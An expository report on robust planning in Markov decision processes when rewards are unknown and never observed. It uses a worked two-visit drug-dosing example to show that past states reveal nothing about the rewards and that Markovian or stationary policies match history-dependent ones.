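# Robust planning in Markov decision processes when rewards are unknown and unobserved

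## The planning problem and its terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose consequences depend partly on chance. It usually includes a reward function, which assigns a number to every step, and the best behaviour is the one with the highest total on average. In many real problems, nobody can specify the reward function with confidence or measures the reward while the decisions are under way, but the planner may still know very well how each action affects the world. Robust planning with unknown rewards means finding a way of acting in these conditions that does well enough whichever plausible reward function is correct.

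### A treatment plan in two visits

*From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* (Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues, 2026) uses an MDP to guide drug doses for older breast cancer patients, with synthetic data on frailty, clinical tests and quality of life. A much smaller problem with invented numbers is enough to introduce the terms. A doctor sees a cancer patient twice, a month apart, and each time chooses between a full and a reduced dose of a drug. At each visit the patient is either fit or frail.

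Fit and frail are the *states* of this MDP, and the two doses are its *actions*. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every combination of current state and action. For example, a patient who is fit at the first visit has a 0.4 chance of being frail at the second after a full dose, and a 0.1 chance after a reduced dose. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of decisions, here two.

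The *reward function* $r$ gives the reward for each combination of state and action and, in some models, next state. The doctor has two candidates. Under $r_1$, the full dose controls the tumour much better, and it earns 3 while the reduced dose earns 1, whatever the patient's state. Under $r_2$, the full dose adds little benefit, so side effects matter more. The reduced dose then earns 2 for a fit patient and 0 for a frail one, and the full dose earns 1 and −3 respectively. Which candidate is right depends on how long each dose keeps the disease away, and nobody will know that until years after the second visit.

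A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *expected return* under $r$ is its total reward averaged over everything chance may do, with the reward function held fixed:

$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the horizon is finite, $\gamma$ may equal 1, as it does for the two visits. Much of the theory concerns an infinite horizon, where a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

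The sum inside the brackets is the *realised return*, the total reward along one trajectory (a single run of states and actions). It is random even when the reward function is certain. If $r_2$ is true, then under the policy "full dose if fit, reduced dose if frail", a patient who stays fit collects 1 + 1 = 2 and a patient who turns frail collects 1 + 0 = 1. These outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected return is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

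### Four classes of policy

By step $t$ the agent has a history $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$ of states and actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sorts policies by how much of that history they use:

- A *history-dependent policy* may choose the action, possibly at random, from the whole history. "Toss a coin for the first dose, then give the same dose again" is one.
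- A *Markovian policy* chooses, possibly at random, from the current state and the time step only. "Reduced dose at the first visit; at the second, full if fit and reduced if frail" is Markovian.
- A *stationary policy* is a Markovian policy that ignores the time step, such as "if fit, full dose with probability 0.7; if frail, reduced dose".
- A *stationary deterministic policy* also leaves out the randomness and always takes the same action in the same state: "full if fit, reduced if frail".

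With $\Pi$ for a set of policies and initials for the classes, the nesting is

$$\Pi_{SD} \subset \Pi_{S} \subset \Pi_{M} \subset \Pi_{H}.$$

The coin-tossing policy shows that the largest class contains more than the Markovian policies. At the second visit, it prescribes different doses for two fit patients whose first doses differed. A Markovian policy cannot do this, because its prescription depends only on the patient's current state and the visit number, which are the same for both patients.

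Simpler policies are easier to put into practice. Grand-Clément points out that a history-dependent policy may require a record of everything that has happened, and that randomised treatment is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out. When the horizon is finite, the distinction between Markovian and stationary policies depends partly on how states are defined. If "fit at visit one" and "fit at visit two" count as separate states, every Markovian policy becomes stationary.

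With a single known reward function, restricting the choice to the smaller policy classes does not lower the best achievable expected return. Chen and Bowling (2012) recall in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* that some deterministic Markovian policy is optimal in a finite-horizon MDP, and that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal in the discounted infinite-horizon case. It is not obvious that a similar result holds when the reward function is uncertain, since under uncertainty it usually helps to base actions on past observations.

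### What the agent sees, and when

In this report, "unknown rewards" means that the agent must choose its policy without having observed any rewards. The term can also describe other situations, such as one in which the agent learns the rewards by trying actions.

1. One reward function $r$ holds from the start and never changes. The agent does not know which one it is.
2. The agent sees the first state.
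3. At each step the agent takes an action, the transition probabilities produce the next state, and the agent sees that state. It sees no reward.
4. After the last action, $r$ determines the policy's score, too late for the agent to use it.

Chen and Bowling model their version of the problem as a game in which the decision maker and chance take turns. The decision maker observes the states but does not observe which MDP chance selected. The rewards count only after the horizon ends.

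In a monitored MDP, a separate process, the monitor, determines whether each reward reaches the agent. A reward the agent doesn't observe is still part of its task. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves the room. The agent stops receiving scores, but its task is the same, since the supervisor would have given the same scores had they stayed. Rewards can also go unobserved because sensors break or because the agent is deployed where nobody has installed the instruments.

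This also distinguishes the problem from the better-known partially observable MDP, in which the agent has an incomplete view of the *state*. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) draws that contrast and calls a monitored MDP "hopeless" if its rewards are never observable. The term fits an agent that starts with no knowledge of the rewards and tries to learn them from experience. A planner that already has some idea of what the rewards might be is better placed, but it must use that idea as well as it can before acting, because it won't observe any rewards that could correct it afterwards.

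### Beliefs, sets and two sources of uncertainty

That prior idea comes in one of two forms. A *reward belief* is a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, for example even odds on $r_1$ and $r_2$. A *reward set* is only a list or region of possible reward functions, with no probabilities attached. The two support different comparisons, as four policies for the doctor show:

| Policy | Expected return under $r_1$ | Expected return under $r_2$ | Average at even odds | Worse of the two |
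|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose at both visits | 6.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Reduced dose at both visits | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Full if fit, reduced if frail | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.35 | 2.9 |

A doctor who holds the even-odds belief and cares only about the average should take the third policy. A doctor who has only the set cannot compute an average. If that doctor wants the best guarantee, the fourth is the best of these policies, and its average under the even-odds belief is 3.35, only slightly below the third policy's 3.4.

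The candidate reward functions must share a unit, because multiplying just one of them by a positive constant can change which policy is best. Rescaling has no such effect when there is a single known reward function. If the doctor scored $r_2$ in units a tenth the size, all its numbers would grow tenfold, and "reduced dose at both visits" would move from the lowest average in the table to the highest, even though nobody's opinion about the patient had changed.

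The table involves two kinds of uncertainty. Transitions are random, so a given patient may or may not turn frail. The reward function is also unknown, which leaves the worth of each outcome uncertain, and this uncertainty does not average out over patients if the same $r$ applies to them all. Under "full if fit, reduced if frail", chance makes the realised return 2 or 1 when $r_2$ holds, and 6 or 4 when $r_1$ holds. The expected return removes that variation and leaves one number per reward function, 1.6 for $r_2$ and 5.2 for $r_1$. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. A policy and a reward belief together give a probability distribution over expected returns, and the paper addresses the risk of a bad draw from that distribution. Most earlier work on risk-averse planning took the reward function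 as known and addressed the risk of an unlucky trajectory.

So the general problem is to choose a policy whose expected returns, taken across the possible reward functions, are good by some robust criterion:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{H}} \; \rho\big( R(\pi, r) : r \text{ possible} \big)$$

where $\rho$ condenses the collection of expected returns, with their probabilities if there are any, into a single score. The worst case is one choice of $\rho$, and an average over the least favourable part of the belief is another.

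### Why a planner may not know the rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature and give three reasons why rewards are hard to specify. People find it difficult to turn a sense of good and bad into exact quantities. They must supply a number for every state and action. They also confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states it leads to are. For example, a doctor may rate "fit" highly because a fit patient can tolerate further treatment, which the transition probabilities already take into account. A planner who stops asking before every number is exact is left with a reward set, which contains the reward functions that are still possible. The limits of this set may come from an expert's rough bounds, from the answers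 so far, or from watching how the person behaves.

A planner can also form a belief about rewards by observing behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain a set of demonstrations, and usually many reward functions explain the same set. The Bayesian version keeps them all and assigns each a probability. Javed and colleagues note that such a belief can also come from earlier tasks, a person's preferences between trajectories, or a hand-written reward function that the planner treats as evidence of what its designer meant. In medicine, *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* proposes estimating patients' utilities from their clinicians' decisions, on the assumption that clinicians try, imperfectly, to give patients what they value. Its main analysis covers a single decision with two outcomes and two treatments, which is much simpler than a full treatment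 plan.

Sometimes the outcome comes too late to guide treatment. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) describes the standard data layout, in which measurements and treatments alternate through the follow-up and the final outcome comes after the last treatment. The problem is acute in cancer care. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, it remains hard to connect a change of dose with an outcome such as longer relapse-free survival, and treatment must also serve several goals, including survival, low toxicity and quality of life.

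Even when the outcome comes late, the agent may learn something about the rewards before then. Wang and Tom let each decision depend on all earlier measurements and treatments, since any of them may help to predict how the patient will fare. In an MDP, the current state must contain all the information from the past that helps to predict future states. If a blood test at the second visit also gave evidence about whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is true, the doctor would be learning about the rewards, and the order of events above would no longer apply.

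### The central claim

When the agent knows the transition probabilities and sees no rewards, its past states and actions give it no new information about the reward function, so a Markovian policy can do as well as any history-dependent one. Chen and Bowling write that "the sequence of past states and actions is not informative" in this setting and that Markovian policies suffice. They make the point in one sentence, without a separate proof, while discussing how large a policy their algorithm has to store. In the same passage they warn that the argument does not extend to uncertain transitions, because past states and actions then carry information about what will happen next.

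The difference in storage is large. A Markovian policy needs one entry for each state at each time step, $|S|H$ in all, where $|S|$ is the number of states. A history-dependent policy needs one for every possible history, and with $|A|$ actions that comes to

$$|S|\,\frac{(|S||A|)^{H}-1}{|S||A|-1}.$$

Chen and Bowling tested their method on a simplified diabetes problem with 9 states, 3 actions and 3 decisions a day. A policy for a problem of that size needs 27 entries if it depends only on the current state and time step, and 6,813 if it depends on the full history of states and actions. With ten decisions, those numbers would be 90 and about 71 trillion. The claim that the smaller policy is enough was not guaranteed to hold for the diabetes problem, because its transitions were uncertain as well as its rewards.

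## Why past states and actions reveal nothing about the rewards

Chen and Bowling's remark that past states and actions are uninformative follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief after an observation. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. So we only need to work out how probable a history is under each candidate reward function.

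### The probability of a history

*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) considers an agent that sees its rewards. The reward function $r$ and the transition probabilities are first drawn from the prior (the belief held before any observation). After that, $r$ affects only the reward at each step, so an agent that never sees the reward sees nothing that depends on $r$.

In symbols, let $p_0(s_0)$ be the probability of the first state, $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the transition probability. The history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$ then has probability

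$$\Pr(h_t \mid \pi, r) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

$r$ appears on the left side but not on the right. Suppose the doctor's patient arrives fit and the policy is "toss a coin for the first dose, then give the same dose again". The history "fit, full dose, frail" has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, whichever reward function is true. After a second full dose, the total reward from the two visits is 6 if $r_1$ is true and −2 if $r_2$ is. The doctor can't tell which from the patient's history, because it is equally likely under both reward functions.

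Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability $b_0(r)$ of each reward function by the probability of the history under it, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$b_t(r) = \frac{b_0(r)\,\Pr(h_t \mid \pi, r)}{\sum_{r'} b_0(r')\,\Pr(h_t \mid \pi, r')} = b_0(r).$$

The history's probability is the same for every reward function, so it cancels. The posterior (the revised belief) equals the prior at every step.

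How the policy chooses its actions makes no difference. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, notes that the posterior is the same for all policies that could have produced the observed data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy's action probabilities cancel out of the posterior, and the agent learns from the environment's responses, whose probabilities remain. Here the only responses are states, and their probabilities cancel too.

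More data does not help either. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this more generally, for models in which the next observation may depend on more of the past than it does in an MDP. If two models assign the same probability to every history that a policy can generate, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds at every sample size. A doctor who treated ten thousand patients without learning how any treatment turned out would still hold the original belief about $r_1$ and $r_2$. A planner with only a reward set cannot rule out any member of the set, because any history that is possible under one member is possible under all of them.

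### The same prior with two different unknowns

Let the doctor start with a belief of 0.7 in $r_1$ and 0.3 in $r_2$. After the history "fit, full dose, frail", the belief in $r_1$ is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.14}{0.20} = 0.7.$$

Had the patient stayed fit, the history would have had probability 0.3 under both reward functions, and the answer would again have been 0.7.

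Now suppose that the doctor knows the reward function and is unsure how well the patient tolerates the drug. Under a "tolerant" transition model, a fit patient stays fit after a full dose with probability 0.8, and under a "sensitive" model with probability 0.2. The prior is 0.7 on tolerant and 0.3 on sensitive. The update rule, which *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives for a finite set of transition models, weights each model by the probability it assigned to the next state that actually occurred. If the patient stays fit, the belief in the tolerant model becomes

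$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.90.$$

| What the doctor is unsure about | Patient after a full dose | Probability under the first candidate | Probability under the second candidate | Belief in the first candidate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Fit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Rewards | Frail | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Transitions | Fit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
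| Transitions | Frail | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

If a doctor is unsure only about the rewards, the doctor's belief about them will be the same at the second visit as it is now. Planning is much harder when the doctor is unsure about the transitions, because the plan should then account for how that belief will change.

### Nothing to gain from exploration

An agent explores when it takes an action to learn from the result, even if another action looks better given what it knows. Expected information gain is one measure of how much it can expect to learn. It equals the agent's current uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after seeing the result. If no observation can change the agent's belief about the rewards, the expected information gain about them is zero for every action and every sequence of actions.

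When an agent doesn't know how its environment behaves, it can often learn more by changing its policy. Murjani and Patel give an example in which an agent can wait or run and sees either "left" or "right" after each action. Under both candidate models, waiting produces each observation with probability 1/2. Running after a wait repeats the previous observation under the first model, but produces each observation with probability 1/2 under the second. An agent that always waits never learns which model is true. If it waits once and then runs, it may see "left" followed by "right", which is impossible under the first model and has probability 1/4 under the second. No change of policy can help the agent distinguish two reward functions that share the same transitions, because the cancellation in Bayes' rule holds for every policy.

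Knowing the true reward function may be valuable. With a belief of 0.7 in $r_1$, the doctor's best plan on average is the full dose at both visits, which averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 4.32. If someone revealed the true reward function before the first visit, the doctor would give full doses under $r_1$ and reduced doses under $r_2$, for an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3.8 = 5.34, so the information is worth 1.02 at that point. If the doctor expects to learn it between the visits, the best first dose is still the full one and the average is 4.86, so the information is worth 0.54. After the second visit, it is worth nothing to this patient. Neither dose can reveal anything about the reward function, so the doctor gains nothing by giving up reward "to see what happens".

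Standard exploration methods can fail badly here. Many are optimistic, meaning they add a bonus to the estimated reward of actions with few observations, and the bonus shrinks as observations accumulate. Kazemipour and colleagues note that a reward the agent can never observe keeps its full bonus, so an optimistic agent keeps trying to observe it forever. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never finds out which. Their algorithm eventually assigns left the worst possible reward and chooses the gold. It first has to try observing the reward, because it isn't told in advance which rewards are observable. A planner that is told none of them are can skip those attempts.

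Useful information about the rewards must therefore arrive before the agent acts or come from outside the process described so far. Chen and Bowling have in mind data from a controlled trial, which shape the belief before the policy runs. In other problems, the agent can take an action that lets it observe rewards. The plant-watering robot in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* can accept a penalty of 0.2 on any step to have its work scored, and *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can push a button to switch monitoring on, also for a penalty. Accepting the penalty for a while can make sense in those problems because the agent gets to observe actual rewards. A planner may also be able to ask a person questions.

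### What the calculation assumes

The cancellation relies on four premises, and each of them can fail in practice.

- *The agent knows the transition probabilities.* If it does not, past states are evidence about the transitions. They become evidence about the rewards too if the belief connects the two, for example if the doctor thinks that patients who tolerate the drug well also tend to be those whose tumours it controls. If the belief treats rewards and transitions as independent, the states still say nothing about the rewards, but the agent has a reason to remember them anyway.
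- *No reward signal reaches the agent.* This includes signals hidden in the state. If an agent's reward is profit and its state includes a bank balance, it is observing its rewards, whatever the formal description says.
- *The states do not themselves depend on $r$.* Both the first state and the transitions must have the same probabilities under every candidate. If a fit patient stayed fit after a full dose with probability 0.6 under $r_1$ and only 0.3 under $r_2$, seeing the patient stay fit would raise the belief in $r_1$ from 0.7 to about 0.82.
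- *Whoever chose the policy did not know $r$.* Dimitrakakis states the requirement as a prior that is independent of the policy. The policy may depend on the belief about $r$, because the agent already has that belief, but it may not depend on which reward function is actually true.

The last premise is easy to overlook, because inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from states and actions, the same data that are uninformative in the calculation above. It can do so because it observes another agent whose actions depend on knowledge of the rewards. Suppose the doctor watches a specialist who has a good idea which reward function is right, and who gives a full dose with probability 0.9 if it is $r_1$ and 0.2 if it is $r_2$. The policy's factor in the history's probability now varies with $r$, and seeing one full dose raises the doctor's belief in $r_1$ from 0.7 to about 0.91. *Active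 Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a harder case, in which an observer must recover a reward rule with internal memory and sees neither the rewards nor that memory. The observer can make progress because the agent's policy is already optimal for the unknown rule, but it still cannot distinguish rules that lead to the same behaviour. An agent that watches only itself cannot learn about the rewards this way, because it chose its actions using what it already knew.

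### Uninformative does not mean useless

If the planner cares only about the average over the belief, the agent can ignore its past. The belief never changes, so the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP whose reward function is the average $0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2$, and some deterministic Markovian policy is optimal there. Under a robust criterion, the least favourable reward function may differ from one policy to the next, so the planner cannot simply average the candidates and solve a single MDP.

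A record of the past is also useful for a reason unrelated to learning. For example, a driver delivers one crate of food a day for two days. Only one of two villages, the northern or the southern, needs food, and the driver will not find out which. On the first day the weather leaves one road open, north or south with equal probability, and the driver takes it. On the second day both roads are open. The weather is unrelated to the villages' needs, so the driver learns nothing about them from the first day.

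A driver who remembers the first delivery can take the other road on the second day. One crate then reaches the village in need, whichever village that is and whatever the weather. A Markovian policy can't do this, because the state on the second day ("at the depot, both roads open") is the same after either first delivery. Its best protection against both possibilities is to toss a coin, and with probability 1/4 both crates then go to the village that doesn't need them. Memory helps here because it records the first delivery, so the driver can balance it with the second.

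The same thing can happen when the planner knows the reward function exactly. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers planners who care about both the mean and the variance of the total reward, and it allows policies to depend on the reward accumulated so far as well as the current state. In the delivery problem, the remembering driver's total reward has zero variance, while the coin-tosser's has a variance of 1/2.

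Chen and Bowling let their algorithm forget the past, but not only because the past reveals nothing about the rewards. Their game also includes an opponent, and they check four conditions on the forgotten information: it must not affect future rewards, it must not affect future transition probabilities, the opponent must never know it, and the player must not remember it later.

The drivers' realised returns differ, but under either reward function each delivers one useful crate on average, so their expected returns are identical. A criterion that depends only on the expected return under each $r$ therefore gives them the same score, and the remembering driver loses its advantage. Showing that a Markovian policy can always match a policy with memory in this way requires a separate argument about scoring, based on visit frequencies, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in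 each state.

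## Why Markovian policies suffice

Over the two days, the driver who remembers the first delivery and the driver who tosses a coin have the same visit frequencies, because on average each drives north once and south once. A policy's visit frequencies determine its expected return under every reward function, and for any history-dependent policy there is a Markovian policy with the same visit frequencies.

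### Expected return as a weighted sum

Let $x_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The visit frequency of the pair $(s,a)$ is the sum of these probabilities over time, with the discount factor applied:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, x_t^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad x_t^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

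When $\gamma = 1$, as in the doctor's two-visit problem, $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$. At step $t$ the agent earns $r(s,a)$ with probability $x_t^{\pi}(s,a)$, so its expected reward at that step is $\sum_{s,a} x_t^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. Adding up the steps gives

$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

If the reward also depends on the next state, the formula still holds once $r(s,a)$ stands for the average reward over the possible next states.

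The patient arrives fit, so the doctor's policy "full if fit, reduced if frail" gives a full dose, and the patient is fit again at the second visit with probability 0.6. The frequency of "fit, full dose" is therefore 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, the frequency of "frail, reduced dose" is 0.4, and the other two pairs have frequency zero. The expected return is 1.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 under $r_1$ and 1.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.6 under $r_2$. Both match the values found earlier.

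The formula separates the policy from the rewards. The policy enters only through $\mu^{\pi}$, which is the same for every candidate reward function because the agent sees no rewards and cannot react to them. The expected return is linear in $r$ when the policy is fixed and linear in $\mu$ when the reward function is fixed, but it is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Grand-Clément shows in a small example that the return contains products of the probabilities used at successive states, since an early choice affects how often a later one arises. Working with visit frequencies avoids those products.

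### Matching a history-dependent policy

Suppose an agent moves up or down at random, with probability 1/2 each, and both paths lead to a state $m$, where the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. One history-dependent policy takes $a$ with probability 0.9 after "up" and 0.3 after "down", so it takes $a$ at $m$ with overall probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A Markovian policy can't depend on which path the agent took to $m$, but it can take $a$ there with probability 0.6. The two policies then have the same visit frequencies.

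The general construction does the same averaging at every state and time step. Given any history-dependent policy $\pi$, define a Markovian policy $\pi'$ by

$$\pi'_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\Pr^{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)}{\Pr^{\pi}(s_t = s)}.$$

This is the probability that $\pi$ takes action $a$ at step $t$, given only that the agent is in state $s$ at that step. If $\pi$ never reaches $s$ at step $t$, the denominator is zero, and $\pi'$ may take any action there.

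Induction over time steps shows that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have the same visit frequencies. Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$.

1. At step 0, $d_0(s)$ is the same for both policies, because neither has acted yet.
2. Suppose $d_t(s)$ is the same for both policies at some step $t$. Then $\pi'$ takes $a$ in $s$ with probability $d_t(s)\,\pi'_t(a \mid s)$. By the definition of $\pi'$, this equals $x_t^{\pi}(s,a)$, the probability under $\pi$.
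3. Under either policy, the probability of each next state is

$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the same for both policies, so $d_{t+1}$ is too, and the argument repeats from step 2.

Step 3 relies on the Markov property. Under $\pi$, the agent may reach state $s$ and take action $a$ after many different histories. After each of these histories, the next state is $s'$ with the same probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so only their combined probability matters. If the next state also depended on the earlier history, the combined probability would not be enough to determine the next state's distribution.

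The doctor's policy "toss a coin for the first dose, then give the same dose again" is a harder test, since the first dose affects the patient's state at the second visit. It has these visit frequencies:

| State and dose | First visit | Second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, full | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Fit, reduced | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Frail, full | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Frail, reduced | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

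The matching Markovian policy also tosses a coin at the first visit. At the second visit, it gives the full dose to a fit patient with probability 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 and to a frail patient with probability 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. Both policies have an expected return of 4.0 under $r_1$ and 2.1 under $r_2$.

The coin-tossing policy gives the full dose more often to frail patients than to fit ones, because a full first dose makes frailty more likely and the policy then repeats the dose. The construction reproduces this seemingly perverse pattern because it copies the policy's average behaviour without improving it.

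### The source of the theorem

The result is usually named after Derman and Strauch (1966), who proved it in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. Their three-page note contains both the construction and the induction, for a system with finitely many states and actions and a given initial state, and remarks that the theorem resembles an earlier one. They wanted to optimise long-run averages of the visit probabilities, sometimes under constraints, and were not concerned with unknown rewards. They knew that the best rule for such a problem may not be stationary, and their theorem showed that it need only use the current state and the time.

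Later authors treat the result as standard. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls it the Derman–Strauch Lemma. *Markovian Policy*, a page of course notes, states that for every initial state and every history-dependent policy, some Markovian policy has the same joint distribution of state and action at each time. Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) devotes a section to the dominance of Markov policies. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a continuous-time version, for systems that change state at random moments instead of at fixed steps.

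Conversely, *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* (2023) starts from any probabilities $x_t(s,a)$ consistent with the transitions and recovers a Markovian policy by the same division. The recovered policy is unique if there is a rule for states the agent never reaches, and the paper has the policy choose uniformly among the actions there. A planner can therefore choose the probabilities first and then compute the policy from them.

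### One match for every reward function

Since $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have the same visit frequencies, the weighted-sum formula gives

$$R(\pi', r) = R(\pi, r) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

A single policy $\pi'$ achieves this for all reward functions. This matters because the doctor has to choose one policy without knowing which reward function is true, so a separate optimal Markovian policy for each would not help. The policy $\pi'$ has the same value as the original under $r_1$, $r_2$ and any other reward function proposed later. Its construction uses neither the reward belief nor the reward set.

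A robust criterion $\rho$ that depends only on the expected returns therefore gives the matching policy the same score as the original:

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{H}} \rho\big(R(\pi, r) : r \text{ possible}\big) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{M}} \rho\big(R(\pi, r) : r \text{ possible}\big).$$

Here "sup" is the highest score that the policies in a class can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. The equation covers the average over the belief and the worst case. It also covers the percentile criteria that Chen and Bowling study, because these criteria rank models by the policy's expected return on each. It covers regret, the gap between the best achievable return under $r$ and the policy's own return, because the best achievable return does not depend on the policy being judged. The criterion $\rho$ need not be linear, or even continuous, since the two policies give it identical inputs.

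The doctor does not need to remember the first dose to balance it with the second, because balancing changes the expected returns only through the visit frequencies, and a Markovian policy can produce the same frequencies. This does not follow from the unchanged posterior alone.

### Stationary policies over an infinite horizon

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor below 1, the policy can ignore the time step as well. The construction now divides discounted totals instead of the probabilities at one step:

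$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{b} \mu^{\pi}(s,b)}.$$

Suppose a tenant decides each month whether to renew a lease or leave for good, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under one policy, the tenant tosses a fair coin in the first month, leaving at once if it lands heads and staying forever if it lands tails. The discounted frequency of "leave" is 0.5, and that of "renew" is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 × 10 = 5. The stationary policy $\bar\pi$ therefore leaves with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 in each month the tenant is still there. It has the same discounted frequencies, 0.5 and 5.

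Month by month, however, the two policies behave quite differently. Half of the tenants who toss the coin have left by the second month, when only one in eleven of the others has. Matching at each time step was the basis of the earlier proof, so the stationary case needs a different one. It starts from a balance equation for the discounted time $d(s) = \sum_a \mu(s,a)$ that the agent spends in each state:

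$$d(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The time spent in $s'$ equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states. This holds for every policy, with or without memory. By the definition of $\bar\pi$, the original policy's frequencies satisfy $\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$, so its $d^{\pi}$ solves

$$d(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

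The stationary policy's discounted times solve the same equation, which has only one solution. If there were two, their difference $e(s)$ would satisfy the equation without the starting probabilities, which cancel. The transition and action probabilities only redistribute $e$ among the states, so the sum of $|e(s)|$ over all states would be at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma < 1$, that sum must be zero. The two policies therefore spend the same discounted time in every state, and because they split that time among the actions in the same proportions, all their visit frequencies agree.

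*The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, uses this result as a key step in showing that memoryless policies are enough for ordinary MDPs. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends the result to infinite and continuous sets of states and actions, such as the positions and movements of a robot arm.

Discounting is essential. In the long run, the coin-tossing tenants occupy their flats half the time on average. No stationary policy can do the same, because every tenant eventually leaves if the monthly probability of leaving is positive, and every tenant stays if it is zero. Derman and Strauch cite similar examples, in which history-dependent rules achieve long-run averages that no stationary rule can. With an undiscounted total, the visit frequencies may be infinite, and *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* shows that a matching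 stationary policy may then not exist.

With a finite horizon, the doctor also needs the policy to depend on the time step, so it must be Markovian rather than stationary. Under "reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail", the patient is fit at 1.9 visits on average and gets the full dose at 0.9 of them. A stationary policy with that proportion would give a fit patient the full dose with probability 0.47 at each visit. The chance of frailty at the second visit would then rise from 0.1 to about 0.24, so the frequencies would no longer match those of the original policy.

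### The result for reward sets

Grand-Clément applies the discounted result to the worst case over a reward set $\mathcal{R}$. His Proposition 4.1 states that, if $\mathcal{R}$ is compact (closed and bounded, in this setting), then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{H}} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{S}} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(\pi, r).$$

Each policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit frequencies $\mu$, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing $\mu$. History-dependent and stationary policies generate exactly the same set of possible $\mu$, so the best worst case is the same for both classes.

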